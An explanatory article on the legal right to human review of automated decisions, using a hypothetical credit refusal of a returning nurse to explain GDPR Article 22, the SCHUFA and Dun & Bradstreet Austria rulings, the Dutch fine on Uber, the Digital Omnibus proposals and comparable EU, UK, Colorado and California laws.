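# The right to human review of automated decisions

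## Automated decisions and the two things human review can do

A right to human review lets someone who receives an unfavourable decision from a computer system ask for a person to look at the case again. Lenders, benefit offices, employers and online platforms use software to make decisions that clerks and managers once made, such as who gets a loan, whose payments stop and which applicants reach an interview. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces. It is solely automated when no human has a real influence on the outcome, and adverse when it refuses, removes or reduces something the person wanted or had. Several laws provide for review of such decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which uses the term "human intervention" for the involvement of a person who can change an automated decision.

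Human review might correct a wrong decision for the person who asked for the review, and it might lead the organisation to fix the system that produced the decision. Whether such corrections tend to lead to fixes matters a good deal to people who receive a wrong decision and never ask for a review.

### From application to refusal

In a hypothetical case, a nurse comes home after eight years in a hospital abroad. She takes a permanent hospital post, rents a flat and, three months later, applies online for a car loan. While abroad, she repaid a loan in full and never missed a card payment, but her domestic credit file has no recent entries.

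The lender's software calculates a score from facts on her application form and from a credit reference agency, a company that compiles records of borrowing and repayment. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote for its bank examiners in 2007 and still publishes, describes how developers usually build a scoring model. They take a sample of past accounts, divide it into good and bad, look for the characteristics that separate the two groups, and assign points to each possible answer. Typical characteristics are past repayment, length of time using credit, time at the present address and time with the current employer. Someone who has just moved back does badly on all four because of that one move.

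The lender then compares the score with a cut-off and does not lend to anyone below it. Suppose the lender converts its scores into probabilities of repayment, the nurse's is 0.84, and the cut-off is 0.90. The software refuses her within seconds and gives "insufficient credit history" as the reason. She writes back and asks for a person to look at her application.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the decision rule in a compact form. The lender approves if

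p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the facts the lender holds about the applicant, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability that a person with those facts will repay, and τ for the threshold. The marks over x and p are there because both can depart from the truth: the facts on file may be false, and the estimate may differ from the real share of such people who repay.

Refusals like the nurse's do happen. Equifax's *Starting over* (2022), an article from the Australian arm of a credit reference agency, follows Nichola Quail, a business owner who returned to Sydney after nine years in New Zealand. A large bank refused her a business card because it wanted a more recent credit history, although she had kept savings accounts there and had always paid on time when she held its credit cards. The bank still refused when she asked for a small limit, even $2,000. Equifax does not say whether software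 or staff made the decision. Record-keeping rules help to explain how a good history disappears. In Ireland, according to the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), the central register keeps information on a loan for at most five years after the borrower clears it, and holds nothing on salaries or deposit accounts. Experian's *Building a credit history if you're new to the UK* says that a good history overseas will not help newcomers there.

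### Three causes of a wrong outcome

The reason given for refusing the nurse's application does not show whether anything went wrong, or what. HSBC UK tells customers that a lender may decline a loan for several reasons, including a thin credit history, missed payments and a score below the lender's internal minimum. It also warns that small mistakes in an applicant's details can affect the result.

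The nurse's file may contain a mistake. For example, the agency may have confused her with a namesake who defaulted, or the form may have stored her monthly salary as her annual one. This would be a processing error, which is a wrong outcome caused by false data or a misapplied rule. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank rejects her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, when the figure results from a clerical slip, an outdated record or an incorrect formula. The remedy is to correct the data or the calculation and run the application again. If the nurse then scores 0.93, she gets the loan, and the reviewer has exercised hardly any judgement. Huang and Grote point out that a bank could catch false entries more easily by showing applicants the records it holds on them and asking whether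 they are correct.

But every entry may be accurate. Among all applicants with an empty recent file and three months at their address, 84 in 100 repay, and the model has estimated that correctly. However, it has no input for a foreign repayment record, and a sensible lender who saw the nurse's record would put her chance of repaying well above 0.90. Hers is then a misfit case, where the lender has applied the data and the rule correctly but the outcome is still wrong because the rule ignores a relevant fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, use an older name, the "broken-leg cue", from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. In it, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg, which is decisive and too rare for the formula to include.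 Running the nurse's application again would give 0.84 every time. She needs an exception from someone with the authority to weigh the foreign record, and the philosophical case for judging people individually starts from cases like hers.

The defect may also lie in the model and affect many people besides her. The developers might have built it from a sample of borrowers who had never lived abroad, so that an empty file nearly always meant financial trouble. People who return from abroad would then get 0.84 as a group, although 95 in 100 of them repay. The FDIC chapter warns that the sample must resemble the population to which the lender applies the model, and that results are likely to drift from expectations when it does not. A systemic fault is a defect in the rule, model, data or procedure that produces wrong outcomes for many people, and the remedy is to change whatever is defective.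 HSBC UK has made such a change. People who apply online for its credit cards can now share their credit history from selected countries. Witherden's report for the consumer organisation Which?, *HSBC to allow international credit history for credit card applications*, puts the number of countries at 12. An applicant with a good record from one of them may no longer need anyone to make an exception.

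Whether a case is a misfit or a sign of a systemic fault depends partly on how many people are affected. If the lender sees one returning emigrant in a decade, an exception is cheap and sensible, but if it refuses several hundred a year, the same omission is a defect in the rule. Processing errors can become systemic faults in a similar way, since an incorrect formula in the software distorts every application processed with it. A reviewer who has only the nurse's file can usually find out whether the data are right and whether some further fact matters, but can't tell from it how many other people the same rule has turned away.

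The lender may also have done nothing wrong by its own standards. By setting a threshold of 0.90, it chose to refuse some people who would have repaid, including 84 of every 100 applicants correctly scored at 0.84. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish a decision that is wrong about the person (she would in fact have repaid) from one that is wrong about what the available facts support. No reviewer can catch every mistake about the person. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a borrower who seems likely to default on all the evidence, but later wins the lottery and repays the loan.

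They add a further ground for doubt, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and equally accurate models can produce different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose the lender trained 100 such models and 30 of them approved the nurse. Then 70 models are wrong if she should be approved, and 30 are wrong if she should be refused, so an arbitrarily chosen model has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, even if her file contains no errors.

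### Individual correction and system feedback

Human review has two functions, which need different evidence. Individual correction replaces a wrong outcome with a right one for the person who asked for review. System feedback uses reviewed cases to change the rule, model, data, threshold or procedure.

A decision changed in the person's favour is not enough to show that individual correction worked, since reviewers can be lenient or mistaken. Processing errors are easy to check: the agency confirms that the default belonged to somebody else. Misfit cases are harder. If the reviewer approves the nurse and she repays, this proves little, because 84 in 100 people with her score would have repaid anyway. To tell whether its exceptions were sound, the bank would have to follow a whole batch of them and compare them with ordinary loans. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit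 Card Activities* (2024), which contains the scoring chapter, tells examiners to look at how well banks make this comparison.

Evidence of system feedback is found elsewhere, in version histories, policy documents and the treatment of later applicants. It must show both a change and a link from reviewed cases to that change. A bank might start to accept foreign credit records because its reviewers kept granting the same exception, or because it wanted more customers among new arrivals. The two look alike from outside, and timing alone does not distinguish them. The FDIC handbook describes one way the link could arise. Banks track exceptions to their lending policy both individually and in aggregate, and a high volume may prompt managers to revise the policy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule amendments, along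 with periodic reviews of recurring issues. The most convincing sign in the nurse's case would be a documented rule change that cites files like hers, after which returning emigrants get loans on their first application.

Either function can occur without the other. The reviewer may read the nurse's foreign record, approve the loan as an exception and close the file. She gets her car, but the model is unchanged, and the next nurse who arrives from abroad gets the same refusal. Alternatively, a reviewer with no power to depart from policy may uphold the refusal but pass the file to the team that maintains the model. That team finds sixty similar cases and changes the rule the following spring, which helps later applicants, but the nurse has long since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

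Neither happened in Nichola Quail's case. She got her business card only after she had built a new record, with utility accounts among other things, that met the requirement she had previously failed. Researchers call this route recourse. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which treats the earlier decision as sound and aims to change a future one, from contesting a decision, which aims to undo it.

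### Who looks at the case, and when

Human review is a second look at a decision by a person, at the request of whoever the decision affects. Staff carry out human oversight as part of their routine work, monitoring, approving or correcting a system's outputs whether or not anyone complains. According to the FDIC chapter, some banks send applications that score within a set band to a member of staff for further judgement. With a band from 0.80 to 0.90, the nurse's application would have reached an underwriter before she was told the outcome, and if the underwriter really considered it, the decision would not have been solely automated.

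The two arrangements give the human different information. An underwriter doing routine work sees roughly the same information the software used. A reviewer also hears from the applicant, who knows about the foreign record and has good reason to mention it. Cohen and colleagues give this as one reason to involve people only on appeal. Another is cost, since most decisions would never reach a human. An audit differs from both. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) distinguishes an appeal, which gives an applicant another review by a human, from a bias audit, which examines the system as a whole and does not reopen individual cases.

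Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. A plausible statement that the nurse has a repayment record abroad might be enough to start a review, but the lender would probably want to see the record before overturning its decision.

It also matters who carries out the review. An internal reviewer can normally see the whole file and may know the people who run the model, but works for the lender whose decision is in question. An outside body, such as an ombudsman or a tribunal, is independent of the lender. So is a court, though it may be answering a narrower question. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes this difference for government decisions in Australia. In a merits review, a reviewer inside or outside the agency considers whether the decision was right and can replace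 it with a new one. A court considers only whether the process was lawful and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Under an arrangement like that, the nurse could win in court and still be refused the loan.

### Appeal rate, reversal rate and override

The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the first decision in the person's favour. Suppose the nurse's lender refuses 10,000 applicants in a year. Of these, 200 ask for a review, and by the end of the year the lender has decided 180 of the requests, 90 of them in the applicant's favour. The appeal rate is 2 per cent and the reversal rate is 50 per cent, but only 0.9 per cent of the refusals have changed. The reversal rate does not show that half of all 10,000 refusals were wrong, because the people who ask for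 a review may differ from those who do not.

An override is a part of oversight in which a staff member departs from a system's output during ordinary work. The FDIC handbook defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who falls short of the system's criteria, and a high-side override as declining an applicant the system would have approved. It calculates the low-side rate as a share of all applicants below the cut-off, and the high-side rate as a share of all those above it. Approving the nurse would have been a low-side override if an underwriter had noticed her foreign record unprompted, but the same approval after her request counts as a reversal.

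None of these measures captures system feedback. The lender in the example could reverse half of the appealed decisions every year for ten years without changing its model.

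## Article 22 of the GDPR and how courts and regulators read it

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data in the European Union. It uses the term "data subject" for the person the data describe, here the returning nurse, and "controller" for the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here her lender. The lender's refusal is a standard example of what Article 22 addresses, because Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes that precede the regulation's articles, mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

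### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint committee of Europe's data protection authorities, published guidelines with examples of both kinds of effect. Losing a housing benefit is a legal effect. A refusal of credit usually isn't, since nobody is entitled to a loan, but it can affect a person just as much.

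The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the working party's successor, reads the word "decision" broadly. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open the possibility that an online platform takes an Article 22 decision when its recommender system selects what to show a user, particularly if the consequences for that user are serious.

Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. A controller may use solely automated decisions if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The nurse's lender would probably rely on the contract exception, and would then have to show that automation is necessary. The working party interpreted this strictly, saying that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive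 method exists. It suggested that an employer might meet this test if it receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and can't practically draw up a shortlist without software.

Paragraph 3 contains the right to human review. A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide suitable safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express one's point of view and contest the decision. The lender would therefore have to let the nurse explain that she has a repayment record abroad, and have someone who can change the outcome consider what she says.

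Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. That law must provide the safeguards itself, and Article 22 does not specify what they must be. Tax and benefit offices are the most likely to use this exception. A claimant whose payments stop automatically may therefore have a stronger or weaker right to review than the nurse, depending on what the national parliament wrote.

Under paragraph 4, a controller may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller must also have suitable safeguards in place.

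Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people that it takes such decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information. Much of the litigation described below began with an Article 15 request, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing how the software reached it.

### A prohibition or a right to object

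Article 22 replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which drew on a French law of 1978. The directive required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A company could automate a contract decision freely if it gave the customer what they had asked for. Otherwise, it needed suitable measures to protect the customer, and the directive's only example was letting the customer put their point of view. The GDPR added the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, as well as the exception for consent.

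Some member states wrote the directive into national law as an outright ban on such decisions, while others gave people a right to object to them. The GDPR kept the phrase "right not to be subject to", so the disagreement continued.

Lawyers who read paragraph 1 as a right that someone has to invoke can point to its wording and its place in the chapter on data subjects' rights, directly after the right to object. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021. Those who read the paragraph as a prohibition rely mainly on how it fits with the others. If automation were lawful until somebody objected, a controller would hardly need consent as an exception. Paragraph 3 would also add little, because a person who invoked paragraph 1 would get a human decision anyway. They also appeal to the article's purpose. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*,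 a lawyer's guide that adopts the prohibition reading, connects the article with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. Regulators have generally adopted the prohibition reading too. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public that such processing is permitted only under one of the exceptions.

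The choice between the two readings matters most for people who never complain. For example, a lender might refuse 10,000 applicants a year, of whom 200 ask for a review. If paragraph 1 is a right to invoke, the lender can automate all 10,000 refusals and must provide a human decision only to those who object. If it is a prohibition, the lender needs a valid exception before it automates any refusal, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint.

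The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA judgment that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. The safeguards in paragraph 3 still work on request. The article therefore protects all 10,000 applicants against unlawful automation, but where automation is lawful, only the 200 who ask will get human review.

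### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The main question in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) was who takes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit reference agency. A lender refused a loan to a person identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no further action, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

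The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as the decision. An applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have taken no decision, or from the lender, which would not know how the score was calculated.

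As a result, a credit reference agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions in paragraph 2. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it, so this is open to dispute when a bank combines the score with its own information.

The ruling is awkward to apply to individual review. Suppose the nurse's lender had adopted an agency's score. She could ask the agency for human intervention, and its staff could correct a false entry or perhaps take her foreign record into account. But only the lender could grant the loan, and it could answer that one of its own staff had looked at the file.

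In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what a person can find out before contesting a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated CK as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved, and a federal court later confirmed that it had not disclosed enough. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities refused, saying the company had already supplied enough information. CK challenged the refusal in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

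The Court held that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving trade secrets.

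The Court tied this explanation to paragraph 3, because people who do not understand why an automated decision went against them cannot properly use their right to state their view or contest the outcome. The nurse would learn from a good explanation that the lender's model used only domestic records, and so would know which document to send. She would not learn how often the model refuses other people who have returned from abroad, since the right of access covers only her own data and the logic applied to it.

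National courts and regulators have continued to take the same approach. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising and data law, Austria's regulator found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

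### When human involvement counts

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person take part in the decision, but the working party's guidelines require that involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's results without any actual influence on them, the decision remains solely automated. PPC Land reports that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took a stronger position on influence in a March 2025 draft. Under the draft, assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when the case calls for it.

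The test therefore has four parts, and an underwriter at the nurse's lender could fail any of them. The underwriter lacks authority if only her manager may approve someone below the cut-off. She lacks competence if she does not know what lowers a score, and so can't see that one move abroad has lowered the nurse's score on four separate characteristics. She lacks the relevant data if her screen shows a score of 0.84 but not the application form. And if she has confirmed all of the last 3,000 refusals, a court may question whether she uses her authority. This last part is the hardest to prove, because perfect agreement may mean that she confirms refusals without considering the files, or that the software was right about all of them.

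The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków reviewed such cases before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court was not satisfied that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that the team had talked to the drivers or what qualifications its members had. The court treated the closures as solely automated and held that the drivers were entitled to know the logic behind them.

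The companion judgments extended this to routine uses of the software. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares and pay, and Ola had to disclose how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work. The companies claimed trade secrecy, largely without success. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments for failing to give two drivers the explanation ordered in the closure case.

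In practice, the burden of proof decided the closure case. Drivers cannot see what happens in an office in Kraków, and they would almost certainly have lost if they had had to prove that nobody there examined their files properly. The court instead expected Uber to prove that its review was real, which gives companies that want to stay outside Article 22 a reason to record who reviewed what, and why.

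The test also has the odd consequence that good human oversight before a decision takes away the right to human review after it. If the lender's underwriter looks at the nurse's file properly before the refusal, Article 22 does not apply, and the nurse loses her right under paragraph 3 to a review afterwards. She might be worse off, since the underwriter would not have heard from her about the foreign record.

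### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority (CNIL), the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint in France in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers and added to it in 2021. The drivers objected to the information Uber gave them, to transfers of their data outside the EU and to automated disconnection from the platform. The CNIL passed the case to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 over information and €290 million in 2024 over data transfers.

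The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. According to the CNIL notice, no human intervened in these decisions. The AP concluded that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations.

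According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software flagged drivers for suspected fraud when, for example, they appeared to have taken a needless detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Uber said that such suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it did not permanently deactivate accounts over suspected fraud without human review. It also denied the AP's finding on low ratings and said that it had never automated permanent deactivations. In The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, however, Uber said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did so, since "no longer" suggests that it once did.

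Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason, and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which the AP also held to be unlawful. The AP has not published its own total, so the public record doesn't show whether the software cut off hundreds of drivers or many thousands.

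The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. PPC Land calculates that it equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine, which may be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

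The dispute is partly about when a human has to become involved. Uber pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. Offering a review afterwards does not make an automated decision lawful if no exception covers it, because paragraph 3 only adds safeguards to decisions that are already permitted.

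The case also bears on whether individual complaints change systems. Uber did change its procedure, but the drivers had complained jointly, through an organisation, to a regulator with the power to fine, which is very different from one driver asking Uber to reconsider one suspension. It is also uncertain whether the complaint caused the change, since the incidents the AP examined ended four years before the fine and the public summaries do not explain why Uber stopped.

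### The attempt to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording, under which a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing grounds applies. The contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under an accompanying recital, a controller would not have to avoid automation just because a human could also take the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the controller should choose the less intrusive one.

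EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that it loosened the test of necessity. The first objection seems weaker, because "only where" still rules out everything not on the list, and the new wording would have removed the doubt about whether people must invoke the right. The change to the necessity test would have mattered more. At present someone can argue that a lender that could afford underwriters does not need solely automated refusals, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

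PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text. This is plausible on the question of necessity, but the proposal kept the safeguards in paragraph 3, so Uber would still have had to offer drivers human intervention. It would also still have had to inform them.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, did not accept the change. They worked from a compromise text of February 2026 that deleted both the amendment and its recital, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) confirms. By May the recital had returned with different wording. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, it specified that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, which is close to what Article 22 already provides.

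The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes its main changes to the GDPR, including those on biometric verification and AI training data, and mentions none to Article 22. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. It had none by late October, when members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Negotiators could in principle restore the Commission's version. The current article applies until a new law takes effect.

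Regulators are preparing to enforce Article 22 more widely. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that volunteer will examine how employers use automated tools, including AI, to screen candidates, and check compliance with Article 22 and the related right of access. The action could show how the same sort of software treats applicants across many employers, which single complaints rarely reveal.

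### What the article leaves open

Article 22 sets no deadline for human intervention. Article 12, which governs requests under several GDPR rights including this one, requires the controller to tell the person within one month what action it has taken, and allows two more months for complex or numerous requests. The request is free unless it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Article 22 does not suspend the decision during the review, so a month's wait that is tolerable for a car loan would leave a driver whose account is blocked without income from the platform.

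The reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision. Paragraph 3 refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller", so an employee of the lender can handle the nurse's request, even one who reports to the manager responsible for the scoring model. The working party asked for a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, but a reviewer can have that authority without being independent. For an outside opinion, the nurse has to complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Either can establish that the lender broke the GDPR, but it is not their role to decide whether she is a good credit risk.

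Another gap is that the article gives people a right to contest a decision but does not specify when the challenge should succeed. A reviewer might check only whether the software applied the lender's rule correctly to accurate data. The nurse would lose on that standard, because her score is below the cut-off. Or the reviewer might reconsider whether to lend to her, and the foreign record could well change the outcome. The working party's guidelines lean towards the second approach, since they call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and a reviewer can make a thorough assessment and still apply the same cut-off.

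Article 22 also contains no express duty to learn from reviewed cases. The nearest provision is Recital 71, under which controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and take measures to correct the factors behind inaccurate data, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. These measures concern the system, and a lender that took them seriously would have good reason to study the decisions it reversed on review. But the recital does not mention reversals, and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but does not create an obligation of its own.

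The working party went further in its list of good practices. It recommended regular checks for bias and error throughout a system's use, with the results fed back into the system's design. This is system feedback, but it starts from tests that the controller runs. The working party covered appeals separately in the same list, recommending a link to an appeals process, agreed timescales and a named contact, all of which help the individual applicant.

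Binding rules elsewhere in the GDPR fill part of this gap. Personal data must be accurate, so a lender that discovers through a review that its software misreads salaries must also correct the data it holds on other applicants. Controllers must also assess the risks of large-scale automated evaluation in advance, and revisit the assessment if the risks change. Both rules are harder to apply to a misfit case like the nurse's, because every entry in the file was true and the risk was there from the start. The lender could satisfy paragraph 3 by granting exceptions one request at a time, without changing the model.

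## Review rights in other laws

Six laws besides Article 22 cover decisions that software makes or influences. They differ most in what an organisation must do once it finds that a decision was wrong. The EU's rules on platform work require it to take steps to avoid making such decisions again, while the others usually require it only to deal with the individual case.

Three of the six are EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets people challenge what online platforms do with their posts and accounts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were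 due to start in August 2026, but one part of the Digital Omnibus has already become law and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal at work from 1 July 2027. The legislation tracker GovBuddy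 provides the final text in *SB 947* (2026).

| Law | Decisions covered | When a human must act | Who reviews | What the reviewer can change | Duty to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Arts. 20–21 | Platforms' decisions on content and accounts | On complaint | Platform staff, then a certified outside body | The platform must reverse an unfounded decision; the outside body cannot bind it | None triggered by complaints; the largest platforms must reduce systemic risks |
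| Platform Work Directive, Arts. 10–11 | Decisions about platform workers that software takes or supports | Before a suspension or termination, and on request | The platform | The decision, with compensation if the platform cannot put it right | Yes, if a decision infringed a worker's rights |
| AI Act, Arts. 14 and 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems | While the system is in use; on request, only an explanation | Trained staff of the organisation using the system | They can disregard or override the output | None triggered by a single decision; developers must correct systems that break the Act |
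| UK Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request | The controller | The decision | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions in seven fields that software materially influences | On request, if commercially reasonable | A trained person whom the company designates | The decision | None in the statute; draft rules mention repairing malfunctions |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based primarily on software | Before the decision | A person whom the employer directs to check | The employer may not use an output that the check fails to support | None |

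### Which decisions the laws cover

Article 22 applies only if no human has a real influence on the decision. The British articles keep this threshold, phrased as "no meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define further by regulation. But Britain has dropped most of the prohibition. A lender there no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law before it automates a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender cannot use a new list of "recognised legitimate interests" as its legal ground. Whichever other ground it relies on, it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

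Colorado's law has a lower threshold. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The nurse would therefore keep her right to a review in Colorado even if an underwriter had studied her file properly before the refusal. The law covers lending, education, employment, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services, but excludes content moderation. Its employment provisions apply only to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so they would probably not help a driver whom the platform lawfully treats as self-employed.

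The Platform Work Directive protects the self-employed as well as employees, and it also covers decisions that software only supports. Under the DSA, users can complain about a platform's decision to remove a post, whether a filter or a human moderator made it, although small platforms are exempt. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a system from the Act's high-risk list, which includes tools for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding on public benefits.

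California's law became narrower on its way through the legislature. Earlier drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the usual term for closing an app worker's account. Legislators changed "workers" to "employees" and removed deactivation from the main duties, although the word remains in a clause on the burden of proof. They also removed workers' right to sue for damages. Under the remaining duties, an employer may never rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss someone, and if it relies on software "primarily", which the law does not define, a human must check the decision. However, once someone has shown in legal proceedings that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

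### A check beforehand or a review on request

California's SB 947 requires a human check before the decision but no review afterwards. The human may check the software's output against personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence, but may also use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes while she helped an injured colleague. A manager could see the 40 minutes in the scanner records and confirm the dismissal. The worker would receive a notice naming someone to contact and could ask for a description of her data, but she would have no right under the bill to have anyone reconsider the dismissal.

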